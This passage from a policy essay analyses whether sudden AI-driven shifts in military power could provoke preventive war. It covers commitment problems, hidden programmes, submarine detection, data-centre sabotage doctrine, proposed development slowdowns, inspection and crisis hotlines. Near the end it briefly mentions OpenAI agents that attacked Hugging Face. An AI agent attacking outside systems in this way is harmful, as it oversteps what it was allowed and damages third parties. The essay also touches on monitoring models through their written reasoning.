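An immediate shift in power leaves no time for concessions, so the declining state attacks whenever the fall in its odds of winning exceeds the losses from war. With ten years' notice, its rival can concede so much beforehand that the declining state does not attack, even if it would be certain to lose a war after the shift. Spreading the shift out also helps keep the peace. The declining state attacks if its odds will drop from 50% to 10% all at once in five years, but not if they will fall by ten points every five years, because each step is too small to justify a war.

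The model assumes that the rising state would give up everything in dispute to keep the peace, which few governments would do. If the rising state offers no more than the present even split, a shift of more than 17 points ten years away leads to war. Warning time therefore preserves peace mainly when the rising state uses it to make concessions.

Some concessions also make the commitment problem worse. *War as a Commitment Problem* finds that the same problem arises in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Advanced chips are an example, because a state that gives them up today will be weaker in the next negotiation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before any state develops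 superintelligence.

### What a fat tail changes

Neither state knows in advance how large a jump will be, so the declining state has to base its decision on the expected fall in its odds of victory. A fat tail in jump size affects that expected fall much less than it affects the average jump, because the odds cannot fall below zero. Once a jump is large enough to make defeat certain, a larger jump would not lower the odds further.

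Suppose a rival is certain to make a jump, and each year of progress it gains lowers the other side's chance of winning a war by ten percentage points. If that chance starts at 50%, a five-year jump reduces it to zero. Two forecasters both put the median jump at one year, but one uses an exponential distribution for its size and the other uses a power law with a tail index of 1.

| | Exponential | Power law, α = 1 |
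|---|---|---|
| Average jump | 1.4 years | Infinite |
| Expected fall in the odds of victory | 14 points | 16.5 points |

With one year's notice, a fall of more than 13 points causes an attack, so both forecasts lead to war. With three years' notice, the threshold is 20 points, and neither forecast leads to war. In this example, the warning time matters more than the shape of the tail.

The tail matters more when only an enormous jump would be decisive and the attacker would lose little by attacking. If nothing short of a 20-year jump changes the odds, the power-law forecaster expects to lose 1.25 points (a 2.5% chance of losing 50), while the exponential forecaster expects to lose almost nothing. Neither would start a war that meant losing 10 points. But if a cyberattack on the rival's data centres would reliably prevent the jump and meant losing only one point, including the risk of retaliation,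 the power-law forecaster would approve it and the exponential forecaster would not.

The effect on peace also depends on which state is likely to make the jump. If two equal states have the same chance of making it first, the expected change in their odds is zero and neither has a reason to attack early. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly argues that no state can be confident of winning, and that this doubt should push rivals towards cooperation. But the doubt may not last, and a state that becomes convinced it is losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear explosions high above the coast to destroy a rival's electronics.

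### Attacks on programmes that may not exist

In the model, both states know that the shift is coming. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied shifts that come from military investments a state can hide. The threat of attack deters the investment when rivals can see it, and peace holds. If they can't see it, a state may hope to finish a weapon before anyone notices, and a rival that suspects this may attack without proof.

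Suppose, in a simplified version, that the rival would lose 40 points if a secret programme were finished and 10 points by attacking. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance that the programme exists is above 10/40, or 25%. The chance settles at 25% because a lower chance would mean no attacks, making it safe to build, while a higher one would make an attack certain and building pointless. Three in four attacks would therefore be mistakes, hitting a state that has no programme.

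If the attacker lost only 2 points by attacking, the chance that the target had a weapons programme would settle at 5%, and 19 attacks in 20 would be mistakes. When attackers lose less by attacking, they deter more programmes, but a larger share of their attacks hit states that have none. Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain why, in 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

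AI research may be even harder to observe than a nuclear programme. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not which model is running inside it. Pruet and colleagues warn that rivals may find it essentially impossible to detect an advance made inside a small data centre. Better intelligence would reduce mistaken attacks only if it could rule out a programme as well as raise suspicions.

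History offers some reassurance, since states have rarely fought preventive wars even when they had a motive. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, or China before its own in 1964. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause such wars are exceedingly rare. In most past cases, then, the shift was probably too small or too slow to cause an attack, so the historical record is weaker evidence about how governments would behave if AI made large, fast shifts common.

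Limited attacks on weapons programmes are more common. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. These cases fit the model's prediction that states will launch attacks that risk few losses when they would not accept the losses of a full war.

### Submarines and the second strike

Nuclear weapons normally make a preventive attack pointless because the victim can retaliate. In the model, c becomes larger than p, so an attacker would lose more than it could win, however much the odds are about to shift. A jump would be most dangerous if it threatened a state's ability to retaliate.

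This is why Pruet and colleagues chose submarine detection as their example of what tenfold faster science could do. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines that their enemies can't find. Researchers have long tried to use AI to detect the faint magnetic trace of a steel hull and to combine signals from different kinds of sensors. AI may also help them discover materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues know of no confirmed breakthrough in such materials.

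Even steady progress in detecting submarines could suddenly undermine a fleet. The table shows the chance that at least one submarine survives a surprise attack, assuming the attacker destroys every submarine it finds.

| Chance of finding each submarine | One at sea | Five at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% |

A fleet of five remains a strong deterrent if the attacker can find each boat half the time, but not if it can find each one 99% of the time. The last column assumes that finding one boat doesn't change the attacker's chance of finding the others. A new sensor that worked against one boat would probably work against all of them, so the true figures could be much closer to those for a single boat.

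An attacker would still risk devastating retaliation. A 5% chance that one submarine survives is a 5% chance of losing many cities. Several nuclear states also have land-based missiles or bombers. The attacker would be relying on a sensor that nobody had used in war. A deliberate attack in peacetime therefore seems very unlikely, even after a large jump in sensing.

The greater danger is that a frightened government, trying to protect its deterrent, might prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an incoming attack. This would make a false alarm far more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI could leave less time for such judgments by speeding up both threat detection and the response leaders expect. It also warns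 that a state could mistake an attack on its sensors or command posts in a conventional war for an attempt to disable its nuclear forces.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

A sudden AI advance in a laboratory may take years to change the balance of power. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior security officials, many of whom thought the ability of armed forces to absorb AI matters most. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. If adoption takes five years, the declining state in the earlier table attacks only if the fall exceeds 28 points, compared with 10 points if the shift is immediate.

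Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the first country to build advanced AI would benefit gradually, as its economy and government adopted the technology, and that accidents and misuse would reduce those benefits. A country that arrived later but handled these problems better could overtake the leader. Jackson focuses mostly on long-term competition rather than war, but the argument implies that a lead in AI research would shift power more slowly than many governments fear.

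Rivals would also respond. A navy that learned of better magnetic sensors could use decoys, change its patrol routes or put more submarines to sea. AI Prospects lists tanks, poison gas and strategic bombing among the weapons that performed unexpectedly when armies first used them. Such uncertainty makes a quick victory harder to count on, but it doesn't help a state that learns about the new weapon only when its rival uses it.

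A discovery can change behaviour even when it has no immediate military use. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Even so, it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

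Software could be the main exception to slow adoption, because a new hacking tool needs no factory. Pruet and colleagues describe a "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. Such an advance could change the odds in weeks.

They also suggest that military planning could improve abruptly. Many operations contain traps, moves that look good until someone follows their consequences far enough. If a trap becomes visible only nine decisions ahead, a planner who improves from looking eight decisions ahead to ten will start to avoid it. A small gain in planning depth could therefore give one side a sudden advantage.

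These doubts prevent a war only if the government considering an attack shares them. Kluth's September 2026 column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes President Trump as saying that "Whoever wins AI wins." A rival that believed this might attack to stop a shift that slow adoption would have prevented anyway. Governments that exaggerate the military value of their AI to raise money or impress voters may also frighten their rivals.

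### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes using the fear of sabotage to keep the peace. If a state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think the threat already exists and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke each kind of attack and building data centres far from cities.

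The two-period model supports part of this idea. If sabotage is easy and reliable, a declining state can prevent the shift without a war. The rising state knows this, so it has little reason to start a project that its rivals will destroy. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, this is the peaceful case, in which everyone can see the investment.

The proposal therefore depends heavily on early warning. Rivals must find the decisive project, understand what it is and reach it while there is still time to stop it. Even Li and colleagues' ideal observer needed most of the available time to confirm that an intelligence explosion was under way. A foreign intelligence agency would see far less, and would risk acting too late if it waited for proof or destroying a harmless data centre if it didn't.

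Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in March 2025 that the comparison between the sabotage proposal and nuclear deterrence is weak. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. Under the sabotage proposal, they would threaten to attack a rival's research once it crossed a certain line. The two sides may define that line differently, so a state could cross its rival's line without knowing it.

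Sabotage might also fail. Suppose a project can continue at any one of five sites, and an attack on each site has an 80% chance of success. If the results are independent, the chance of disabling all five is only about a third. A successful attack might set the project back by a few months, but its owner would then protect it better. The attacker would have to strike again, probably with more force.

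Supporters can reply that governments will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, so agreed limits are safer than improvised ones. That seems right for large training runs, which need huge sites and a lot of electricity. It is less convincing for a discovery that lets a small group get the same result with far fewer chips. A doctrine that works for visible projects could even encourage states to move their research into hidden ones.

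### Slowing the race

Slowing development is another way to gain warning time. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. In late November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined American legislation that, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, would bar developers from using their latest models to build new ones for 60 to 90 days and let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily.

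Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days.

The growth law for AI research gives a rough idea of the effect. In the earlier example, with a three-month delay before each improvement could be used, the logarithm of software quality doubled about every 6.4 months. This doubling time is proportional to the delay.

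| Extra wait before a new model can help with research | Doubling time of the logarithm |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 months |
| 14 days | 7.4 months |
| 60 days | 10.6 months |
| 90 days | 12.7 months |

A 90-day wait would therefore roughly halve the pace, if companies could not avoid it through many small updates to older models. It would work without any warning of a jump because it would apply to every new frontier model. But a model could still be dangerous as soon as a company finished training it, and the wait would not slow ideas that come from people or older models.

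An American law would also bind only American companies. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies released two generations a year and each 90-day wait set them back three months, they would lose up to six months a year. The lead would disappear in one to two years unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

Losing some of that lead would have mixed effects on peace. With a smaller American lead, China has less to fear from an American jump and less reason to attack or sabotage. If China then pulled ahead, the United States would have the same fear. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,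 thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China.

One of those ways is to restrict chip exports, and Amodei supports three bills that would do so. The restrictions would help preserve the American lead while American companies slow down. But they would also make China's expected decline steeper, and in the model a steep expected decline is what drives a state to attack. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that tighter controls would strengthen the American position in negotiations over an AI treaty. Whether the controls make war less likely may depend on whether the United States would really relax them in return for a deal.

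Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) of American systems. If so, China would soon share in an American jump, and the balance of power would shift less. Better security would keep dangerous models away from more governments and criminals, but it would also make a jump more one-sided. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve this kind of security.

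In the OpenAI post that published the company's loss record, Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers slow down together by agreeing not to take pretraining loss below a certain level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Companies would then agree on a new limit and a new milestone.

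A loss limit would not require anyone to detect a jump in progress, but it assumes that dangerous abilities appear only below the chosen loss. Later training can raise ability while loss stays flat, so a limit would have to cover that training too. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside loss. Rival governments also could not check each other's loss figures without testing each other's models on agreed text.

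OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman favour a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Relative capability is closer to what matters for safety and the balance of power, but nobody can measure it reliably. Loss is easier to measure but a poorer guide to danger. An agreement between rivals would probably need several measures, since each side would look for progress that a single measure missed.

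### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that a large company with one family of models can easily afford the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, but that these requirements would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise predicts that such rules would stifle new companies.

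Sacks is right that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies if the law covers them. But a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would exempt nearly all small companies. The risk of capture depends mostly on where Congress sets that threshold and who can later change it. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, so exempting every small developer would leave a gap.

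In September, Sacks also asked why companies that want to slow down don't do it. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier and need nobody's permission. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can act alone, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that slows down can't be sure its rivals will follow. This is the commitment problem again, and a law could solve it within one country.

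Sacks also objects to who would do the checking, saying that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to police Anthropic's competitors. The American Conservative points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but a government could avoid the problem by choosing and paying the inspectors itself. Mowshowitz, who supports audits, doubts that a law could stop companies from gaming their risk reports.

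Others think the plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove the prize that makes a race dangerous if every capable state observed it. If only one state observed the ban, it would have to trust its rivals even more than it would under a waiting period.

None of these rules exists yet in American law. The September accord between the companies and Trump is voluntary, and the president resists anything that might slow the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). By Wiblin's count, the next Congress will have 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need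 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. A foreign government therefore has little reason to plan on such a law passing soon.

### Inspection and communication

A slowdown can reassure a rival only if the rival can check it. Kluth compares the United States and China to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both would do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Players can learn to cooperate if they play repeatedly, because each can punish the other for cheating. Repetition helps less with AI if cheating successfully once could produce a decisive jump, because there might be no next round in which to punish it.

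Inspectors therefore have to catch cheating quickly relative to how long the cheating takes. Suppose they have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project.

| Time the project needs | Chance of discovery before it finishes |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 36% |
| 6 months | 74% |
| 12 months | 93% |

Inspectors who would catch most year-long secret projects would miss most two-month ones. If AI shortens research projects, an inspection system that reassures both sides today may not do so in a few years. A pacing rule would help inspectors as well as engineers, because a secret project that needed several generations of models would have to break the rule for longer, giving inspectors more time to detect it.

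Pruet and colleagues propose two measurements that could help governments judge how much warning they have. National inference compute is the rate at which a country can run AI models of a given quality. Compute mobilisation latency is how long a country's chips take to be ready after its government decides to use them for a national purpose. If a rival could redirect its civilian data centres within a week, an agreement that limited only its military ones would give about a week's warning.

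AI Prospects suggests that states could verify limits on each other's weapons without revealing sensitive details. It expects AI to help by producing provably secure software for such a system. However, rivals may need the system before AI can build it. They could start by counting chips and inspecting the largest data centres, which would miss small projects but would not depend on a future breakthrough.

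More openness is not always safer. Pruet and colleagues note that a government that understands its rival better may become more confident that it could win a war. If inspectors confirmed that a country was far behind, they would remove the doubt that had been discouraging its rival from attacking. Inspectors should therefore check that both sides are keeping to agreed limits without revealing military weaknesses, such as a flaw in a submarine's defences.

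Direct communication in a crisis needs the least warning, because governments can use it even after a jump surprises them. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese military network instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the attack for the start of an American operation. American officials could have called Beijing, shared technical evidence, and shut the agents down while Chinese officials watched the attack stop, though the call alone would not have proved that the attack was an accident.

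A hotline helps with misunderstandings about what is happening now. It can't solve the commitment problem, because a leader's assurance about how a much stronger country will behave in five years is no more believable by phone. Governments would have to set up the hotline in advance, agree on which incidents to report, and practise using it. They can do all of this without agreeing on how likely a jump is.
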